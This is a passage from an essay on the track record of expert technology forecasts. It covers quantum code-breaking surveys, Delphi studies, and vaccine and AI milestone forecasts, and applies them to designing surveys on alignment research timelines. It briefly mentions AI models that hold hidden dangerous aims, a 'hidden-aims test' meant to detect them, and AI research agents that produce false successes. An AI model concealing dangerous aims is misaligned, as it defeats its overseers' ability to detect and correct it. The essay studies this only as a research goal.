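The 2019 figures come from Sevilla and Riedel (2020). *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* reports the shares of experts who thought a break by 2030 or by 2035 was "likely or highly likely". If those shares exclude experts who answered "about 50%", the 2019 panel was even more hopeful than the table suggests.

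The last two columns hardly changed between 2019 and 2023. Graps (2022), in *Quantum Cryptographic Threat Timeline*, likewise reports that the middle estimate in the 2021 edition, which had nearly fifty respondents, was about fifteen years. For several years, then, respondents expected a code-breaking quantum computer in roughly fifteen years, so the expected date moved about a year later each year.

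At least one respondent in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* said they had given about the same probabilities since 2019, knowing that this pushed the date back. This is consistent if the chance of success is the same every year. An expert who thinks the chance rises over time needs another reason to repeat the same probabilities, such as disappointing news every year. But an expert who can predict next year's disappointing news should already have given later dates.

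The low readings are more hopeful from 2022 onwards. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) gives low readings of 10% for ten years and 31% for fifteen. If the panel had kept the same calendar dates in mind, its ten-year figure would have risen to about 18% by 2024. The actual figure was 19%. The high reading rose more slowly, from 27% to 34%. Some respondents said in 2023 that they had become more pessimistic, so the panel's views probably didn't all shift in the same direction.

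A reader of the headlines would miss that the panel's forecasts for the mid-2030s returned, after seven years, to roughly where they started. In 2019, half the panel gave at least even odds for about 2035. In 2024, 10 of 32 experts did so for 2034, and in the latest edition, 13 of 26 did so for early 2036.

### The jump in March 2026

The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, March 2026), had as its main finding that the timeline had accelerated. It put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 28–49%, up from 19–34% and the highest ten-year estimate in the series. The chance within fifteen years was 51–70%.

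Marin Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, reviewed the edition in an article also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. He reports that Mosca and Piani saw the rise as a return to the pre-pandemic trend, helped by recent breakthroughs. (The previous low reading was 19%, not the 14% he gives, which was the high reading for five years.) The experts had good reason to be impressed. Google had shown an error-corrected qubit that lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit it was made from, and a new theoretical result had cut the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 from 20 million to under one million.

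Ivezic also warns about the panel's small size, but overstates how much two or three people changing bins could alter the averages. If three of the 26 experts each moved up by one bin, neither reading could rise by more than 5 points. The high reading rose by 15, which would take about ten such moves.

Changes in membership could have had a larger effect, because the panel shrank from 32 experts to 26. If the six most pessimistic experts of 2024 had left and nobody had changed their mind, the readings would have risen from 19–34% to 23–42%.

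The two editions also came out about fifteen months apart. Even if the 2024 panel had not changed the calendar dates it predicted, the readings would have risen to about 23–39%. Adding the two effects gives roughly 27–47%, close to the 28–49% that made the headlines. This is an extreme case, since the six departures probably did not all come from the pessimistic end, and new members may have joined as well. The experts probably did become more optimistic, but by less than the jump suggests.

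To address this problem, Mosca and Piani repeated their comparisons in 2024 using only people who had answered every edition. Estimates for a given calendar date were more consistent within that group. But the group shrank from 20 people in 2022 to 18 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and people who keep answering for years may differ from those who stop.

The organisers also have a stake in the answer. They declare in the 2024 edition that evolutionQ sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks. An early date is good for that business. They publish the full counts, so readers can redo the averages, as in the table above, but it is harder to check how they choose whom to invite. Ivezic has interests of his own, since he runs a consulting firm in the same field and recommends his own method of tracking progress instead of the survey. But he usefully points out that none of the 26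 experts was based in China, although the experts saw China as the most likely challenger to North America's lead.

### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

The five-year forecasts from 2019 and 2020 have expired. In *Quantum Horizon*, Gershteyn and Alber (2026) found that no code-breaking quantum computer existed in June 2026, and that the best machines had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

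In 2024 Mosca and Piani described that year's high reading for the five-year horizon, 14%, as the highest so far, so the readings for 2019 and 2020 can't have been higher. A forecast of 14% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of about 0.02. The panel therefore did well, but the test was easy. Somebody who had said 1% would have scored better, though the outcome was less than 1.2 times as likely under that forecast as under the panel's (99% against 86%). The two forecast periods also overlap by about four years, so they amount to little more than one test.

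Harder tests will come in 2028 and 2029, when the five-year forecasts from the 2023 and 2024 surveys fall due. In each survey, one expert gave a chance above 70%. The ten-year forecasts from 2019 also fall due in 2029.

Even then, a public "no" may be wrong, because a government that had built such a machine would have strong reasons to hide it. According to Ivezic, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

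### Expert dates and hardware trends

Researchers can measure progress in quantum hardware, so they can check expert forecasts in a way that alignment doesn't allow. Sevilla and Riedel extended past trends in the number of qubits and their error rates. Their model gave less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 before 2039, and a median date of about 2050, well after the experts' dates. They thought even this was optimistic, because it assumed that exponential progress would continue.

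However, they assumed a fixed target of about 4,100 error-corrected qubits, which has turned out to be too pessimistic. A 2025 paper reduced it to 1,730. Progress came from better algorithms as well as better machines, so a trend in hardware alone couldn't capture all of it.

Gershteyn and Alber allowed for a falling target, and added a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough qubits and getting them to work together reliably. Their hardware model still centres on about 2052, whereas they place the centre of the expert surveys around 2038–2040. Giving the two equal weight produces about a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The combined median is 2046, a date that is not especially likely under either source. The chance by 2035 rises from 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight to 24% if they get three quarters.

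Sevilla and Riedel also made a shorter-term forecast, giving less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate basic fault-tolerant computation (computing reliably despite faulty parts) before 2026. By their definition the forecast was right. Google's error-corrected superconducting qubit was a memory, which stores information without computing anything, and Sevilla and Riedel had set their threshold at an error rate of one in a billion billion. A newspaper reader could still reasonably have thought that Google's result proved the forecast wrong.

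### Asking about one route

Most people who read the quantum survey want to know when their encryption will stop protecting them. The survey covers only one kind of machine and one kind of encryption, so their encryption could fail earlier than the respondents estimate.

Even if quantum computers are the threat, they could break much of the internet's encryption before they can break RSA-2048, because much of the internet relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a smaller quantum computer could break. Shaw, in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls the long focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" for this reason. Mosca and Piani have kept their question the same so that they can compare editions, but it has become less relevant as a result.

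Encryption could also fail without a quantum computer if an AI model found a mathematical weakness that let ordinary computers break a widely used scheme.

That discovery would not count towards the survey's question, since nobody would have built the quantum computer. It would not affect the record of an expert who had given the machine a 1% chance by that date. But an organisation that had planned its move to safer encryption solely around the quantum forecast would have been tracking the wrong risk.

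Alignment surveys can mislead readers in the same way, making success look either too unlikely or too likely. A panel may correctly forecast that no team will pass the hidden-aims test by 2032, while some other method makes AI systems safe enough to use. Or a team may pass in 2029, and a model may then cause a disaster through a flaw the test wasn't designed to find. Organisers should therefore also ask about the outcome itself, such as when a named panel will judge that developers can detect dangerous aims in their models *by any method*. If experts give 20% for interpretability by 2032 and 45% for any method, a funder learns that more than half of the probability they give to success depends on other methods.

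### Using this with alignment forecasts

The calendar test is easy to copy. Suppose a panel in December 2026 gives a 4% chance that a team passes the hidden-aims test within one year, 20% within five and 25% within six. If a year goes by without a pass, the same beliefs imply a five-year chance of about 22% in December 2027. If the panel then answers 22%, its forecast has not moved. An answer of 15% means that the panel now expects a pass later than it did before, and 35% means that the experts have seen something encouraging or that the panel's membership has changed. To tell these two explanations apart, the organisers need to report separately on the people who answered both times.

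A yearly survey may be too slow for alignment. Ivezic lists several results on quantum code-breaking that appeared within weeks after the latest survey closed, too late for the experts to consider them. If superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, as Irving expects, a yearly survey would be completed only two or three times before then. Asking fewer questions every three months would be more useful, as long as the experts don't get tired of answering them.

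The expected date for fusion power slipped by almost half a year per year, but that rate doesn't justify adding half again to every alignment forecast. Fusion researchers have to build enormous machines, and a single experiment can take decades. Much interpretability research needs only a model and some computing power, and AI agents already do part of the work. Alignment dates could therefore slip less than fusion's did, or move more in both directions.

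The quantum experts' confidence in eventual success doesn't carry over to alignment either. Most of the panel expects a code-breaking machine to be built eventually, because nobody has found a fundamental obstacle and everyone agrees on what the machine must do. In 2024, 28 of the 32 experts gave it at least a 70% chance of arriving within thirty years. Alignment researchers disagree about whether there is a fundamental obstacle and about what a solution must do. When a quantum forecast slips by five years, the most likely explanation is that the engineering is taking longer than people hoped. The same slip in an alignment forecast could also mean that the research agenda will never work, so survey organisers should ask for the probability that it never succeeds each time they ask for dates.

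## Checking against other research forecasts that have come due

Repeated surveys on fusion power and quantum computers show how experts' predicted dates changed, but neither technology is finished, so the final error is unknown. Experts have also predicted dates for many breakthroughs that have since happened or are now decades overdue. Some of those dates were decades too early and others decades too late, so a funder cannot correct an alignment forecast just by shifting it in one direction.

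### RAND's forecasts from 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) was the first published Delphi study. Its organisers approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first suggested advances it considered urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. For 49 of these, members then estimated the probability that the advance would happen in each of a series of periods, and the organisers calculated the date by which each member gave it an even chance. Two more rounds of feedback followed.

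Two of the dates were almost exactly right. The panel's median for an X-ray laser fell between 1983 and 1986, and physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory demonstrated one in 1984. The item also covered gamma-ray lasers, which still don't exist. The median for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes was 2000. That year, doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in infants born without a working immune system.

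Other dates were badly wrong. The panel expected fusion power in 1986, limited control of the weather in 1990 and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses in 1994, none of which has arrived. The upper quartile for all three was 2000, so about three quarters of the panel gave each at least an even chance of happening by then.

In *The Delphi Method*, Theodore Gordon (2016) looks back at his own study and, in what he calls a cursory review, lists 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses. His list of hits is generous, because the contraceptive pill had already been on sale in the United States since 1960 and surgeons had been transplanting kidneys since 1954. Automatic translation eventually worked, but the panel's median forecast, between 1971 and 1975, was roughly thirty years too early for anything most people would have found useful.

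Reviewers can also be too harsh. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts gravity control among the clear misses. But the panel's lower quartile for gravity control was 2030, so the forecast isn't due yet, even though it looks unlikely to come true.

The space forecasts went wrong for a different reason. The organisers pictured a permanent base on the Moon in 1984 and people on Mars in 2000. The space panel gave remarkably narrow ranges for the next fifteen years, which the organisers attributed to the firm timetable for missions. That timetable depended on budgets that Congress began to cut later in the decade.

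Two other sets of forecasts from the 1960s were also too optimistic. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling), contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey reviewed their own predictions, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967 for the end of the century. About 45% came true, though Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95%.

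### Japan's thousands of topics

Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts when specific advances will happen over the next thirty years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised. This figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of the dates, though people often quote it as a success rate. The reviewers did not compare expected years with actual ones, because they often couldn't tell exactly when a topic had been realised.

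The word "partly" also matters a great deal. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, gives the position about twenty years after each survey in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011):

| Survey | Topics | Share expected relatively soon | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 24% | 28% | 36% | 36% |
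| 1977 | 656 | 32% | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 27% | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 13% | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2% | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If the 1971 dates had been good medians, at least half of the topics that had come due should have been realised. The experts were far too optimistic if only full realisation counts, but they did respectably if partial realisation is included.

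The sample for the 1971 survey was also slightly biased towards success. According to *The 5th Technology Forecast*, from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the reviewers assessed 530 of the 644 topics. They included topics with forecast dates before 1991, and later ones only if they had already been realised. If 50 of the 530 were later topics, removing them would lower the success rate from 64% to about 60%.

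Later Japanese surveys had far fewer topics that experts expected to be realised soon, so a smaller share of each list had come due after twenty years. They also had more topics about widespread use, which reviewers find hard to judge and often mark as partly realised. The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% therefore doesn't show that the experts got worse at forecasting.

A later review covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001, and again found about 70% at least partly realised. Staff at the Institute for Future Engineering first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then asked a network of experts about the unclear cases (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023). "Partly realised" could mean that a topic was not clearly defined but had come true to some extent.

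One 1992 topic closely resembles interpretability. The experts expected researchers to clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons in the brain by 2018. Reviewers marked this as partly realised at the end of 2009, and Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that came true more than five years early, all of which were only partly realised. Reviewers could be just as generous to a panel that forecast when researchers will "understand" AI models, whatever its members had predicted.

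Yokoo also describes topics whose forecast dates kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer cells from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they said 1999 or 2003, depending on which panel answered, and in 1992 they said 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, completed in 2010, experts expected a suitable drug to be developed in 2023. The expected wait was between 13 and 21 years in every survey.

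By contrast, experts were too pessimistic about cloning. Shortly before February 1997, they predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. That month, scientists in Scotland announced that Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, had been born the previous July. Experts could easily make the same mistake about alignment, since AI companies don't publish everything they know.

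### A vaccine and cheaper energy

In June 2020, Patrick Kane, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada. The typical best guess was around September 2021, about fifteen months away, and the typical earliest date was in summer 2021. Everyone aged 16 or over in the United States was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021, ten months after the survey.

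The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years, so the experts had already allowed for an extraordinary effort. But governments paid companies to build up production before the trials had finished, and the companies overlapped stages they would normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading so widely that enough trial participants quickly became infected to show whether the vaccines worked. The clinical investigators described earlier were far too optimistic about finishing their own trials on time, so medical experts don't always err in the same direction.

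Energy experts were also too pessimistic, in their case about costs. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple statistical models, which assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year or each time total production doubles. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer for all but one technology. The experts and the models still both underestimated progress on almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market changes had sped up progress across the sector.

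The models' success is a reason to collect yearly scores on a fixed alignment test, such as the number of hidden aims that teams identify. After several years, organisers could compare the experts' dates with a trend line, but only for goals that someone has found a way to measure.

### AI milestones that have come due

The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected some milestones too early and others too late. Their combined forecasts gave AI an even chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker by about early 2020, and a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in July 2019. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 respondents were still forecasting when this would happen. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023.

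The forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. The 2016 forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90.

Respondents had also moved their dates in the wrong direction for some of these tasks. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with those in later surveys, and found that 15 had moved later. The gamma curves they fitted start at the date of the survey, so they can't show that AI could already do a task. They kept every 2016 task on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do it.

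In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated risks to humanity and answered many shorter-term questions. In 2025 the institute reviewed the questions that had come due. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20%, and the specialists had given them 21%, 25% and 44%.

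Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, they were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-run risk, so the results don't settle which group to trust about AI catastrophe.

Forecasts made only a year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to review 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some background in AI, and half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

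| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
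| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24% around the time people were answering. Many forecasters expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. People who expected human-level AI sooner predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later.

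Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four areas during 2025. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of these medians was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category. An alignment question that relies on a company's own safety framework could also become impossible to score if the company changes the framework.

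### The Riemann hypothesis and the 60% forecast

The median expert gave 60% on LEAP's question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, which had a 2040 deadline. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, settled the question about fourteen years early. Researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had put solving such a problem among the tasks they expected to take longest.

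The result counts only modestly in favour of the more confident LEAP experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an expert at the upper quartile gave the outcome an 81% probability, 2.7 times the 30% given by an expert at the lower quartile.

The early date is more surprising than the outcome. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply about 7% by November 2026. An expert who expected AI to get steadily better at mathematics would probably have given even less. A forecaster who had given 50% by then would have assigned about seven times as much probability to what happened. That is reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that the panel underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics.

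The track record of forecasts about mathematics is much weaker evidence about alignment. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, though no one has proved it, and they can check a proposed proof step by step. Much alignment research lacks both an agreed statement of the problem and a comparable way to check a solution.

### Direction and size of the errors

| Event | Forecast made | Expected | Outcome | Error in the forecast |
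|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray laser | 1964 | 1983–1986 | 1984 | About right |
| Correcting some genetic defects | 1964 | 2000 | 2000 | About right |
| Fusion power | 1964 | 1986 | Not by 2026 | At least 40 years too early |
| General immunisation | 1964 | 1994 | Not by 2026 | At least 32 years too early |
| Stopping cancer from spreading | 1977 | 1993 | Not by 2009 | At least 16 years too early |
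| Cloning livestock from body cells | About 1997 | 2015 | 1996 | 19 years too late |
| COVID-19 vaccine for the US public | 2020 | September 2021 | April 2021 | 5 months too late |
| Costs of six energy technologies in 2019 | Before 2019 | Higher costs | Lower for almost all | Too pessimistic |
| AI matching the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| Robots folding laundry at shop speed | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too early |
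| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (specialists), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 | 5 and 10 years too late |
| AI company revenue at the end of 2025 | About a year earlier | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | About half the true figure |

Having a clear target doesn't explain the pattern. Fusion power is about as clear a goal as an X-ray laser, but the panel was right about the laser and at least forty years too early on fusion. Clear targets mainly make errors easier to see. In AI they may also bring success sooner, because developers can train models on any task that a computer can mark, as they do in mathematics and programming.

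**Money** explains more. It brought the vaccine forward, and budget cuts are part of the reason nobody has built a base on the Moon. Yokoo found that cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and space. But in medicine, experts blamed technical problems for more than 75% of the topics that hadn't been realised. Governments have spent heavily on cancer research for decades, yet the forecast date for stopping its spread kept moving. Money seems to help most when researchers already know which steps remain.

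In the Japanese forecasts, experts had expected 46 of the 1992 life science topics to come true after 2010, but reviewers judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were early. These results don't support the idea that engineering is easier to date than discovery, even though engineers know what they are building. It may be more useful to distinguish work that researchers can repeat cheaply in a laboratory from work that requires large, expensive machines. Most interpretability experiments are of the first kind.

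**AI speeding up research** helps to explain the early proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't explain the errors about cloning or the COVID-19 vaccine, and it didn't make the forecasts for green hydrogen come true. If this speedup matters for alignment too, its effect will probably be uneven. A panel's date for the hidden-aims test could be much too late, because AI agents can run and score practice versions of it, while its date for reliable supervision of superintelligence could be much too early.

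These cases don't support a standard correction, such as adding ten years. Before panellists give their ranges, organisers could instead show them a few past forecasts that were too early and a few that were too late. Reading about both fusion and the Putnam competition would give panellists a reason to consider dates well outside their first guess.

### Why the published cases may mislead

Most expert forecasts are never checked in public. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that forecasts often belong to the client who paid for them, and that forecasters have little incentive to go back to old ones. The forecasts that do get re-examined tend to be famous or striking. A roughly correct forecast of an ordinary advance is less likely to appear in an article, or in a table like the one above.

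Early results also give a biased picture of recent AI forecasts, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2040. Suppose experts correctly give each of 100 milestones an even chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance every year. About 13 will happen in the first two years, at least eight years before the median date. Someone who looked only at those 13 would conclude that the experts were far too pessimistic, even though their probabilities were correct. The Riemann hypothesis and the 2016 milestones that arrived early are cases of this kind.

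Reviews that cover every question due on a fixed date, like the one for 2025, avoid this problem. An alignment study can also avoid it by publishing all its questions at the start, each with the date when the organisers will score it.

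## Comparing the elicited date with forecasts of advanced AI

A funder who has a panel's curve for an agenda still needs to know how likely it is to succeed before the AI systems it is meant for arrive. In 2022 Apart Research tried to estimate this for alignment as a whole, using the 2037 date from the London meeting. It described the date of a solution by a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, drew random dates from that curve and from a Metaculus forecast for AGI, and counted how often the solution came first. The answer was 58.7%. (The formula names Metaculus's question on "weak" AGI, but the answer fits the site's forecast for full AGI much better. In October 2022 the medians were 2028 and 2040, and a solution centred on 2037 would seldom beat a date centred on 2028.)

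Apart Research meant the calculation only as an illustration, but others could easily repeat its two flaws. About 7% of its bell curve for when alignment would be solved lay before 2022, though nobody had solved it by then. These impossible dates all counted as successes because they came before any possible date for AGI. Removing them lowers the answer to about 56%. The calculation also treated the two dates as independent, as if learning that AGI will come early should not change the estimate of when alignment will be solved, and a commenter objected to this.

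### What a link between the dates does

Suppose an agenda's success date *S* is centred on 2037 with a spread of 10 years, and the date of AGI, *A*, is centred on 2033 with a spread of 6. (These inputs are only illustrative, though 2033 was also the AI safety leaders' median.) If both follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that success comes first is

*P(S < A)* = Φ( (2033 − 2037) / √(10² + 6² − 2*ρ* · 10 · 6) )

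where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no correlation, the chance is 37%. With a correlation of 0.8, it drops to 26%, because dates that move together less often overcome the four-year gap between their centres. If the agenda were the one expected four years earlier, the same link would help, raising the chance from 63% to 74%.

These curves still have Apart's first flaw, because about 16% of each lies before 2027. Cutting both curves off at 2027 and rescaling them lowers the two answers to 31% and 17%. A real study should simulate dates from the experts' fitted curves instead.

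The correlation is hard to choose, and some values can imply things that an expert would reject. In this example, a correlation of 0.8 means that the expected date of success is 2029 if AGI arrives in 2027, and 2045 if AGI arrives in 2039. The chance that success comes before AGI falls from 37% in the early case to 16% in the late one, so a later arrival makes success in time less likely. Few people who want to slow AI down would agree with that. At a correlation of 0.6, the expected lag is four years whenever AGI arrives, and below 0.6 a later arrival makes success in time more likely.

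It is easier to ask each expert how likely the agenda is to be ready for AGI that arrives early, late or in between:

| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance the agenda has already succeeded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2031–2036 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| After 2036, or never | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | | | 30% |

The forecast dates for the agenda's success and for AGI should come from the same person. Suppose one expert expects the agenda to succeed in 2028 and AGI to arrive in 2030, while another expects success in 2060 and AGI in 2050. The average dates are 2044 for success and 2040 for AGI, so the agenda looks late, although one of the two experts expects it to succeed before AGI arrives.

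### What moves both dates

AI systems that bring AGI closer can also help with alignment research. A comment in *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* argues that people are unlikely to solve alignment, or build a convincing test for misalignment, independently of AGI. But AI help may speed up crisp tasks more than fuzzy ones, and it can also produce false successes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research agents with the same training may share the same errors, so ten papers that seem to confirm one another could all rest on one mistaken assumption. The calculation would count such a false success as success before AGI.

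The link can run the other way too, because alignment research can make models more useful and so bring AGI closer.

Forecasters are also surprised by the same developments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. METR later estimated that one company's pace was about double the earlier one. A panel that underestimates how fast AI improves will probably give dates that are too late both for AGI and for any alignment work that AI can do.

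A pause in AI development can delay AGI more than it delays alignment research. In the independent example, if a pause moved the centre of the AGI forecast from 2033 to 2036 while alignment researchers continued at the same pace, the chance that alignment research succeeds before AGI arrives would rise from 37% to 47%. The gain would be smaller if those researchers were waiting for stronger AI assistants.

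Organisers should also ask experts who expect alignment research to succeed after AGI what they are assuming. Someone who says 2033 for AGI and 2045 for alignment presumably thinks people will still be able to do the research between those dates.

### Why calendar dates go stale

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check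 the assessment.

The effect on individual researchers could be much larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because growth in computing power has not sped up. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that, and perhaps ten times as fast now that the easier ideas are gone. These figures depend on a very simple model. Alignment researchers with the same tools might speed up by a similar amount, or by much less if their main bottleneck is deciding what a result means.

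A change in the pace of AI progress can reverse the order in which an alignment agenda succeeds and AGI arrives. In October 2025, a hypothetical expert expects an agenda to succeed in six years and AGI to arrive in seven. Better AI would speed up four of the agenda's six years of work, but not the other two, which consist of arguments between people. If AI progress then doubles in pace, AGI arrives in April 2029 and the agenda succeeds in October 2029. The agenda now succeeds six months after AGI instead of a year before it, even though the expert was right about how much work remained.

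AGI forecasts also change quickly. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was June 2033; by mid-2026 it was November 2030. With the illustrative spreads and no correlation, that change alone lowers the chance that alignment research succeeds before AGI arrives from 38% to 30%. Comparing a new alignment survey with last year's AGI forecast could easily produce an error of that size.

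### Asking about the order directly

The organisers can avoid some of these problems by asking about the order of events:

> What is the chance that a team passes the hidden-aims test before a majority of this panel agrees that AGI, as defined here, exists?

The Metaculus question that drew a 1% forecast had this form. The form lets experts account for the link between the dates without putting a number on it. But like the "on track before AGI" statement in the AE Studio survey, it doesn't show whether a pessimist expects AGI soon or thinks the agenda would fail even with more time. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that alignment is 10–20% done and says it is unlikely to be finished in time, but that conclusion depends on the author's own dates for superintelligence. A study should therefore ask for the dates as well, and show experts any contradiction between the two sets of answers.

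"Before AGI" also needs a precise milestone. Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first weakly general AI is September 2027, and their median estimate for the time from then to superintelligence is about 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, and different people answered each question, but the result shows that combining separate forecasts into a deadline is risky.

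Another option is to replace the date with a level of AI capability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measured progress in "effective compute": how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. An alignment question could then be:

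> What is the chance that a team will have passed the hidden-aims test by the time the best model reaches 100 times the effective compute of the best model of December 2026?

If AI progress speeds up, AI will reach the level sooner. That alone doesn't require experts to change their answers, but they may need to because people will have less time for the work that AI can't speed up. The organisers could ask for one answer if AI takes two years to reach the level and another if it takes six.

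The level also has to remain measurable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A benchmark can no longer show which level models have reached when most of them get nearly everything right. The organisers should name a second measure in advance, and also ask for a calendar date in case both measures stop working.

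### The time needed to put a solution into use

An alignment method that passes a test doesn't make anyone safer until developers use it. Someone first has to repeat the result on newer models, build the method into training or release checks, and persuade companies to accept the cost. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than people, and that the methods may not work on more capable ones. Developers may also have to decide how to train an AGI system well before anyone announces one.

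Suppose all this takes two years, and there is also a 30% chance that the agenda never succeeds:

| | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success before AGI, supposing it succeeds eventually | 37% | 26% |
| In use before AGI, supposing it succeeds eventually | 30% | 17% |
| In use before AGI, allowing for never | 21% | 12% |

The last row assumes that the chance of never succeeding doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Experts may think it does, for example if they expect research to fail often because AGI arrives first and developers move to a different kind of model.

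An alignment method may need to be ready for more than one generation of AI. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. If a method had an independent 90% chance of being ready for each of five generations, it would have a 59% chance of being ready for all five.

### What a published study should state

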